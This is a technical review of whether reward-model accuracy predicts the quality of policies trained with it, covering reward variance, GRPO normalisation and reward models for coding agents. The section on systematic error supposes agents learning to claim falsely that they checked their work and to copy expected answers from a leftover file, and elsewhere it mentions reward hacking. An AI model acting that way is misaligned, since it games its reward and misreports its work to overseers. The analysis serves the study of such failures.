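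Frick and colleagues found the strongest positive link. They used each reward model to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and select the pairs for DPO. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. They looked for measures that would have predicted the votes, and combined the data into a benchmark called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), with 12 measures over 12 domains.

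Accuracy on human-labelled pairs predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker domains instead of its average accuracy. A reward model's ability to rank whole chat models in the right order had almost no correlation with the votes, which fits the earlier point that training depends on single comparisons. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

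These figures are encouraging, but with nine reward models and dozens of combinations of measure and domain, some combinations will correlate strongly by chance. The differences between policies were also small. The best scored 1216 on the Arena scale and the worst 1172, so people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error.

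Chen and colleagues reported the most surprising result, that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than highly accurate ones. Their tasks covered the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to questions. The study is weak evidence that higher accuracy makes policies worse. The reward models that judged the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test. The finding also depends on which reward model produced the best policy. Even if accuracy made no difference, the best of many policies would usually come from a reward model other than the most accurate one.

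### RewardBench 2: good at selecting, worse at training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of selection and training with the same starting policy. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Most prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

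In the selection test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result over seven tests. A high correlation is unsurprising because the benchmark is itself a small selection test and the reward models ranged from very poor to very good.

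The team then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, with $\beta=0.05$, and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
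| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at selection, yet they barely improved the policy. In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the PPO results differ by only 1.2.

Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between the published benchmark and PPO scores is 0.72, but this positive correlation comes almost entirely from reward models that nobody would use. It falls to 0.21 without the single worst reward model, and to −0.72 without any of the three that learned from reversed labels. For the nine in the first row alone, it is −0.26. Malik and colleagues do not report these correlations, and the negative ones are poor evidence of a negative relationship because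 the groups were picked after seeing the results.

The method may also partly explain the similar results in the first row. Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best saved version of each policy. This hides any decline later in training and may make the reward models look more alike than they would in a single run with fixed settings.

Malik and colleagues' main explanation is lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different teams trained them from there. The paper calls a reward model "on-policy" if it comes from the policy's own line of training and "off-policy" otherwise. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, those terms usually describe whether the training data came from the current policy.

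Comparing three of the reward models comes close to isolating the effect, because all three were trained on the same two datasets, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. The one built on Tulu scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and its policy scored 60.4. The two built on Llama Instruct scored 72.6 and 72.1, but their policies scored only 54.5 and 55.8. The choice of prompts had a smaller effect. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on a different set of prompts produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

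It is unclear why lineage matters so much. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's own answers, so they judged the policy's initial responses well. The problem probably arises during training, when the policy may move towards responses that these reward models misjudge. The scale of the scores could also matter, because the same $\beta$ restrains the policy less when scores vary more. The gap remained when the team reduced $\beta$ to 0.0325, but that is a modest change. The team also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which could steer a policy from another lineage towards worse responses.

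Other benchmarks have the same problem. The 17 reward models' scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE correlate with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 or higher, and show the same difference between selection and training results.

### Why selection is easier to predict

The earlier studies show a similar contrast between selection and PPO. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the outcome of selection and at 0.64 with the outcome of PPO. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, best-of-16 gains ranged from 5.8 to 10.3 points across reward models, while the PPO averages hardly differed.

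Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model keeps judging the kind of answer that the test measured. Its influence is also limited. Picking the best of $n$ responses moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of about

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 responses, however flawed the reward model is. PPO has no such fixed limit. It repeatedly changes the policy and asks the reward model to judge the new responses, so small errors can build up. Distance from the starting policy may not be the whole explanation, though. Frick and colleagues consider selection from 32 responses, where the formula gives 2.5, to be about as large a shift as PPO typically produces.

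The way a reward model spreads its scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy alone may not show how useful a reward model is for training.

### Tests from 2026

More recent work has looked for measures that predict training results better than ordinary accuracy does. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

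Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons. A reward model might prefer a sympathetic reply because it contains bullet points, for instance, and the policy would then learn to write bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, it rejected the reasons behind 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The team's fidelity score counts a pair only if both the choice and the reason are right:

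$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{choice}_i\text{ correct}]\;\mathbf 1[\text{reason}_i\text{ correct}]$$

Across a handful of reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. In the published results, the correlations for the six reward models built on Qwen3 are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Within this small group, accuracy is a fairly good predictor and fidelity is somewhat better. RRM-32B is the only reward model in the comparison not built on Qwen3, which may have contributed to its failure.

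A comparison within the Qwen3 family gives better support for checking a reward model's reasons as well as its choices. Lai and colleagues trained one 14B reward model to make correct choices and another to make correct choices for correct reasons. Both scored 65.7% on PPE's human preferences, but the second scored higher on fidelity, which measures how well a reward model's reasons match reference explanations (48.1% against 35.6%). The policy trained with the second reward model averaged 61.7, against 59.4 for the first. This is only one pair of runs, so the result is not conclusive. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and judged the match, so the fidelity scores partly depend on one model's standard for a good reason.

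In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model's accuracy on individual users' preferences predicts training results. Each pair in their benchmark has two responses of similar general quality, one that meets a particular user's requirements and one that ignores them. They used six reward models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small policy, with PPO. A larger Qwen model then judged the answers against each user's requirements.

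The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the result was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16. For two older benchmarks of personal preferences, it was 0.14 or less. These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. The team points out that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, which makes each reward model's accuracy more certain but doesn't add reward models to the correlation.

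### What carries over to terminal agents

The finding most likely to carry over to terminal agents is that a reward model's success at selecting responses doesn't show that it will succeed in training. This held across several policies and reward models, and nothing about it seems specific to conversation. Lineage is also a reasonable concern, since developers of terminal agents often take the reward model and the policy from different model families. Such a mismatch doesn't always prevent improvement, though. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model from the InternLM2 family raised Llama's Arena score by 26 points, although this was with DPO, where the reward model was used only to choose pairs.

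Extra accuracy may stop helping at a different point for terminal agents than for chat models. Chat reward models read one short answer, while a terminal agent's attempt can include dozens of commands and their output. On Plan-RewardBench, long inputs made several judges less accurate than guessing. Many reward models for agents may therefore still be in the range where accuracy matters, as it did for the three that learned from reversed labels. We can't tell from chat benchmark scores where that range ends for terminal work.

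Another difference is that terminal tasks usually have tests that check the result. Chat studies mostly measured human votes, another model's judgement or an average over unrelated benchmarks, and any of these can hide an improvement in one skill. Ivison and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from a larger reward model in maths, where answers can also be checked. When the training prompts came from the maths benchmark's own training set, the best policy's score rose from 46% to 62%. This gives some reason to expect reward-model quality to matter more for terminal agents than for general chat, but the benefit was inconsistent. With general prompts, the 70B reward model trained on mixed data did worse at maths than the smaller one trained on a single dataset.

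In Frick and colleagues' study, a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted human votes better than its accuracy on correct answers did. This supports choosing a measure that fits the goal. For a coding agent that must pass hidden tests, that measure is how accurately the reward model tells passing attempts from failing ones on the same task.

How much the quality of the reward model matters may depend on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A strong penalty keeps all the policies close to where they began, which may be one reason decent reward models gave such similar results. With little or no penalty, a better reward model can help more and a flawed one can do more damage. Ivison and colleagues found that a 70B reward model worked well with a weaker penalty than a 13B one trained on the same dataset. Wen and colleagues used no penalty and still found a moderate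 correlation, but with another reward model as the standard. TMax limits how much the policy can change in one step, which is a different safeguard because many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started.

The training algorithm may also matter. Most of these results come from PPO and DPO, whereas developers usually train terminal agents with group-relative methods such as GRPO. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) did train a policy with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and 90 training steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it could remove any part of the lineage problem that came from their scale in PPO. It would still have the problem if the cause was the policy drifting towards responses that the reward model misjudges.

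## Why can a more accurate reward model be a worse teacher?

Held-out accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. A reward model can order every pair of attempts correctly and still give scores so close together that the policy hardly changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this and tests it on small chat models. Whether the result applies to a terminal agent depends largely on whether the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group.

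### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues define the reward variance of a reward model $s$, for a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[s(x,y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(s(x,y)-\bar s(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(s(x,y)-s(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $\bar s(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses. The second form is half the average squared gap between two random responses. Reward variance therefore belongs to a reward model and a policy together. Responses that the policy almost never writes add almost nothing to it, however extreme their scores.

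The main theorem concerns a trainer that maximises the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed for the policy's average true reward to rise by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\big(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[s(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and how strongly the network's outputs react to its weights. Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. Because of the cube root, a variance 1,000 times lower raises the minimum time only tenfold. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

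A short calculation shows where variance comes in. The gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[s]=\mathbb E\big[(s-\bar s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[s]\big\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[s]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

If the scores are nearly equal, the gradient is close to zero at the starting policy. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives also shrink as the variance of the scores falls. The weights therefore stay near their starting values for a long time, and so does the policy's average reward, whichever reward function is used to measure it.

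### Perfect order, slow training

A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy much more slowly than an inaccurate one. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models. The first orders every pair of responses correctly but fits all its scores into an interval of width $1/T$, where $T$ can be arbitrarily large. Its variance is at most $1/T^2$, and the training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. The second gives one good response a score of 1 and puts the others far below it, mostly in the wrong order. Its accuracy is close to zero, but the policy soon concentrates on that good response.

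This doesn't make high accuracy a disadvantage. In its general form, the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so there are fast and slow reward models at nearly every level of accuracy. The second reward model works only because its one confident score is right. If it had given that score to a bad response, the policy would have learned that response just as fast. The proof simplifies training by assuming that every response has its own adjustable parameter and that training uses the exact gradient.

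A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to response A, another only to response B, and both responses are good. A policy that often writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B but almost never A. Similarly, pass/fail tests give a strong signal to an agent that sometimes solves a task but none to an agent that never does.

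None of this affects selection, where the reward model picks the best of several responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task, because it only requires ranking the responses correctly. This is one reason a reward model's success at selection may not predict its success in training.

### Experiments on small chat models

The policy in the first experiment was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model called ArmoRM served as the true standard in place of human judges. The team trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts, from all to none, for which the pairs were the policy's own responses. The other pairs came from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. A sixth, artificial reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001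 on half the prompts, which leaves the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged. The team then put each reward model's scores on a common scale, using one mean and one standard deviation for all prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
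| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO, which compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The true reward rose much more slowly with the artificial reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM, which was used to measure the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Low variance therefore slowed early improvement, and low accuracy limited how far the policy could improve.

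After the first of six epochs, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations depend heavily on the artificial reward model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five reward models in the same order, so those five alone can't show which of the two matters. The 0.83 correlation is also the highest of several. In four variations with a 1B policy, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance predicted the rise in the reward model's own score much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.94 in the same four variations.

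The second experiment used four public reward models to train six policies. The table shows the gain in true reward.

| Policy | GRM, Gemma version | GRM, Llama version | Tulu 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
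| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| *RewardBench score* | 88.4 | 90.9 | 74.5 | 65.4 |

Each of the three smallest policies did best with a different reward model, as the third theorem would suggest, although the lead for Pythia-1B is within the margin of error. The three larger policies all did best with the reward model that had the highest RewardBench score. RM-Gemma-2B shows that high reward variance is not enough. For all six policies, it had the highest variance and the reward it assigned rose the most, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward. It was also the least accurate on every policy's responses.

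### Four attempts scored by two reward models

To see how accuracy and variance combine, suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, and two succeed and two fail. Model 1 orders all four success–failure pairs correctly, but its scores are close together. Model 2 spreads its scores widely but gets one pair wrong, because it scores a failure 0.5 and a success 0.4. In this example, each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score.

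| Attempt | Result | Model 1 score | Model 1 advantage | Model 2 score | Model 2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.51 | +0.005 | 0.9 | +0.425 |
| 2 | Success | 0.52 | +0.015 | 0.4 | −0.075 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.49 | −0.015 | 0.1 | −0.375 |

A simple measure of how much the agent learns is the average of advantage times success:

$$U=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,y_i$$

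If a small training step of size $\eta$ multiplied the probability of each attempt by $1+\eta A_i$, the success rate would rise by exactly $\eta U$. A real network shares its weights across attempts, so $\eta U$ only approximates the actual change.

| Advantage | Model 1 | Model 2 | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus mean | 0.005 | 0.0875 | 0.25 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

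When only the mean is subtracted from the rewards, the agent learns 17.5 times as fast from Model 2 as from Model 1, even though Model 2 is less accurate and makes one successful attempt less likely. When the result is also divided by the standard deviation, the agent learns faster from Model 1, almost as fast as from the hidden tests.

The reason is that $U$ is the covariance between score and success, which is a product of three factors:

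$$U=\rho\,\sigma_s\,\sigma_y$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between score and success within the group, $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The reward variance is $\sigma_s^2$. Model 1 has a correlation of 0.89 and Model 2 has one of 0.61, but Model 2's scores are about 26 times as spread out. Dividing the product by $\sigma_s$ leaves $\rho\,\sigma_y$, so only the correlation then distinguishes the two reward models.

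A higher learning rate could make up for low reward variance if the variance were equally low on every task. Adam, the usual optimiser, already adjusts for the overall size of the gradient. It is harder to correct for a reward model that separates attempts well on some tasks and poorly on others, because all tasks share one learning rate, and tasks where attempts get similar scores then have little influence. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all rewards by a constant didn't change their results. They point out that a trainer estimates the gradient from a few samples, so scaling up a weak signal also scales up its noise.

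### What group-relative training ignores

As noted earlier, subtracting the group's mean cancels a shift common to all attempts at a task, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Both the shift and the scale can differ from task to task. If the scores on task $x$ change to $s'_i=a_x s_i+b_x$, with $a_x$ positive, then

$$s'_i-\bar s'=a_x\,(s_i-\bar s),\qquad \frac{s'_i-\bar s'}{\sigma_{s'}}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

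*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same fact in its analysis of rewards built from weighted criteria, where the total weight cancels under GRPO.

This limits what we can learn about GRPO from the first experiment on reward variance. The artificial reward model, which was perfectly accurate, differed from ArmoRM only by a factor of 0.001 on half the prompts. Division would cancel that factor, so the artificial model would teach exactly as ArmoRM does, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that trainers add to avoid dividing by zero.

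Because of the two invariances, some calibration errors in a reward model don't change a GRPO update that includes the division. These include being too optimistic or too pessimistic about whole tasks, and too confident or too cautious about them. For example, multiplying Model 2's scores by 0.1 and adding 0.9 gives 0.99, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.91. As probabilities, these would imply that about 95% of attempts succeed when only half do, but the standardised advantages stay the same.

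Without division, overconfidence on a task gives that task too much weight, and calibration has some value. Suppose that among attempts at a given task, a score of 0.7 really does mean a 70% chance of success, and likewise for every other score. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,y)=\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

so all the reward variance is genuine signal, and each task influences training in proportion to how well the reward model can separate its attempts. This is a good theoretical argument for calibration, and Shum and colleagues make another alongside their training runs. But it requires calibration within each task. The usual ECE pools all tasks, and in the earlier two-task example it gave a perfect result to a reward model with no variance within either task.

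### Noise in nearly tied groups

Division by the standard deviation has a cost when the scores in a group are almost equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each score as true quality plus noise,

$$s_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \sigma_s^2\approx\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. After division, every group has advantages of the same overall size, and the share that reflects true quality is

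$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a group whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 97% of the variance in the advantages is signal. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of only 0.01, about 4% is signal. GRPO gives both groups equally large updates. If it only subtracted the mean, the second group's update would be about a sixth as large as the first's.

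The same paper tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its score on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. On math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the formula predicts when $\tau$ is zero.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. The team trained a 7B policy once with division and once with a fixed multiplier of 6 instead. The version without division improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on a separate instruction-following test. This was a single diagnostic run, and the multiplier may also have changed the effective learning rate.

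Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that dividing gives larger advantages to prompts with low variance. This weighting can stabilise training when the rewards are reliable. Another possible remedy is a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that standardisation treats every score in a group as equally reliable, and reports less reward hacking with such a model on three preference datasets.

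For terminal agents, nearly tied groups are likely to be common, because when an agent fails every attempt at a hard task, a good reward model should give all of them low scores. TMax filters out groups with identical rewards, but it would keep these groups because learned scores are almost never exactly equal. A trainer could instead skip groups whose scores vary no more than the scores from grading a single attempt repeatedly. That would also discard some groups in which one failed attempt was better than another.

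### Does the variance result hold for GRPO?

For pass/fail rewards, variance still matters after division. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the size of the GRPO gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, when each reward is +1 or −1. The reason is that the average size of the standardised advantages is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|A_i|=2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

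where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 1 when half succeed, 0.87 when a quarter do and 0.35 when one in 32 does. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also concludes that the gradient is largest at a success rate of one half, and both papers use this to decide which tasks deserve more attempts.

This doesn't carry over to learned scores. The success rate fixes the variance of pass/fail rewards, but a reward model's scores can be stretched or compressed at any success rate. *MMR1* (2025) argues that the link between reward variance and progress still holds in GRPO after constants are rescaled. That can't be right in general for learned scores, because multiplying every score in a group by ten multiplies their variance by 100 but leaves the standardised advantages unchanged. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting a reward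 model's scores to raise their variance during GRPO training. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, such an adjustment can help only if it changes the relative spacing of the scores.

Razin and colleagues repeated part of their second experiment with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain (0.131, against 0.067 to 0.101 for the other three). For Llama-3.2-1B, the four results were too close to tell apart. We would expect this if dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the effect of variance. They sampled two responses per prompt, and in a group of two, the standardised advantages are always +1 and −1, however far apart the scores are. Accuracy doesn't explain the Pythia result either. Two reward models were both 70.0% accurate on Pythia's responses, but one produced almost twice the gain of the other.

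*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the importance of score gaps. It replaces GRPO's standardised scores with ranks. Of eight responses, the best gets an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them. *GOPO* tested this on Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a learned reward model to train them on tasks such as summarisation and chat. The rank version earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout training, and a language-model judge preferred its responses at most stages. On summarisation, the 8B policy trained on ranks matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100.

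Using ranks in the four-attempt example would favour the accurate reward model even more, with $U$ at 0.67 for Model 1 and 0.33 for Model 2. If a policy trains well on ranks alone, within-task accuracy is close to the right measure, and neither variance nor calibration adds much.

But the comparison isn't quite even. With eight responses, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under ranks and 1 under GRPO, and that alone makes the updates about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and also observe that their policies moved away from the starting point faster. Some of the benefit of ranks may therefore come from larger steps.

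The result also fits poorly with the gains from removing the division. Removing it gives more weight to tasks where the scores are far apart, while ranking discards the size of the gaps, yet both changes improved on standard GRPO. The experiments used different reward models and tasks, and all involved open-ended writing or following instructions. For terminal agents, it is safest to report within-task accuracy together with the spread of scores on each task, and to state whether the trainer divides by that spread.

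### Random and systematic error

Two reward models with the same accuracy and the same variance can still make different kinds of mistakes. Write a score as

$$s_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i+b\,z_i$$

where $f_i$ is true quality, $\varepsilon_i$ is random error, and $z_i$ is 1 if the attempt has some irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The constant $b$ is the reward model's bias towards that feature.

Random error pushes the policy in a different direction each time, so its average contribution to the update is zero. Over $n$ groups, the average error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. In a run the size of TMax's, with about 4,000 groups, it would fall to roughly a sixtieth of its size in a single group. Random error still makes training slower and less steady. For pass/fail rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that random mistakes slow learning under GRPO but don't reverse it, as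 long as the verifier passes right solutions more often than wrong ones.

When a reward model systematically favors some feature, attempts with that feature get a bonus in every group that also contains attempts without it, and training makes the feature more common. A reward model can have this flaw and still have high held-out accuracy. Suppose 5% of attempts end with a statement that the agent has checked its work and found no errors, and that these statements are unrelated to success. A reward model always ranks attempts with the statement above the rest but otherwise makes no mistakes. It misorders a success and a failure only when the failure has the statement and the success doesn't, which happens in about 4.8% of pairs, so its accuracy is about 95%. A second reward model with purely random errors and 85% accuracy scores much lower, but its errors don't consistently reward any feature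 that the policy could learn to produce.

The harm from this bias depends on the feature. Once every attempt ends with the statement, the bonus is the same for all of them and cancels like any other offset. The agent then makes a meaningless claim, but training still rewards real success. The bias does more harm if the feature can grow without limit, as the length of an attempt can, or if it replaces the work. For example, a reward model that prefers attempts that copy an expected answer from a forgotten file over honest solutions will teach the agent to look for more such files.

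A reward model's errors can be random even if it gives the same attempt the same score every time, as most trained reward models do. These errors average out only if they are unrelated to anything the policy can learn to do more often. A language model used as a judge usually also varies its score for the same attempt, because it samples its answer. Averaging several gradings reduces this variation, but not a bias that all the gradings share.

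*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* measured both problems by collecting 16 responses to each of 100 prompts and scoring each group ten times. With model-based scoring alone, a response's advantage changed sign between gradings 18.6% of the time, which is random error. The reward also ranked a response that met fewer of the prompt's checkable requirements above one that met more in 14.8% of cases, and consistent bias could also contribute to these errors. Adding a small program that checked those requirements cut the sign changes to 11.8% and the wrong rankings to 3.1%. Repeated grading was enough to detect the sign changes, but detecting the wrong rankings required the independent standard that the programs provided.

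## What happened when coding agents were trained with better and worse reward models?

Coding agents trained with clearly worse reward models performed much worse, and several of those training runs collapsed. But each experiment compared only a few reward models, usually with one training run for each, and the better and worse reward models often differed in several ways. None of the experiments shows whether a small improvement in a reward model produces a better agent.

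SWE-RM, by Shum and colleagues, comes closest to answering the question. They trained agents to fix bugs in software projects by running commands and editing files, then tested the agents on Terminal-Bench as well.

### How SWE-RM scores an attempt

SWE-RM is a yes/no classifier. It reads the whole trajectory and the patch (the agent's final changes to the code), followed by a question asking whether the agent resolved the user's request. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

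$$s=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". The score always lies between 0 and 1. The underlying model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

To get training data, Shum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max attempt tasks from four public collections. This produced more than 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable. They used hidden tests to label the trajectories. They dropped every task that no attempt had solved, reasoning that such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions.

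A later audit of SWE-Gym, one of the four collections, supports that decision. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 74% of the tasks a 9B model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes. But 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved also had such a test, so SWE-RM probably still learned from some wrong labels.

### What made the reward model better

Training reward models on more data helped them select better attempts, up to a point. Those trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally made better picks as the number of candidates grew, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 made worse ones. Having more candidates raises the chance that a bad attempt gets an unusually high score. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection little but halved the expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.137 to 0.067. ECE did not fall steadily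 with more data, and it rose from 0.158 at 2,000 trajectories to 0.232 at 5,000.

The reward model's context length mattered a lot. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the reward model could score only 0.5% of the attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and the attempts it picked solved 66.8% of the tasks, no better than a single attempt (67.0%). With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of the attempts, and its picks solved 73.0%. Doubling that limit raised this to 74.4%, but it let the model score very few additional attempts, so some of the 1.4-point gain may be luck.

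The most informative ablation varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data.

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | RM@32, Flash | RM@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
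| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

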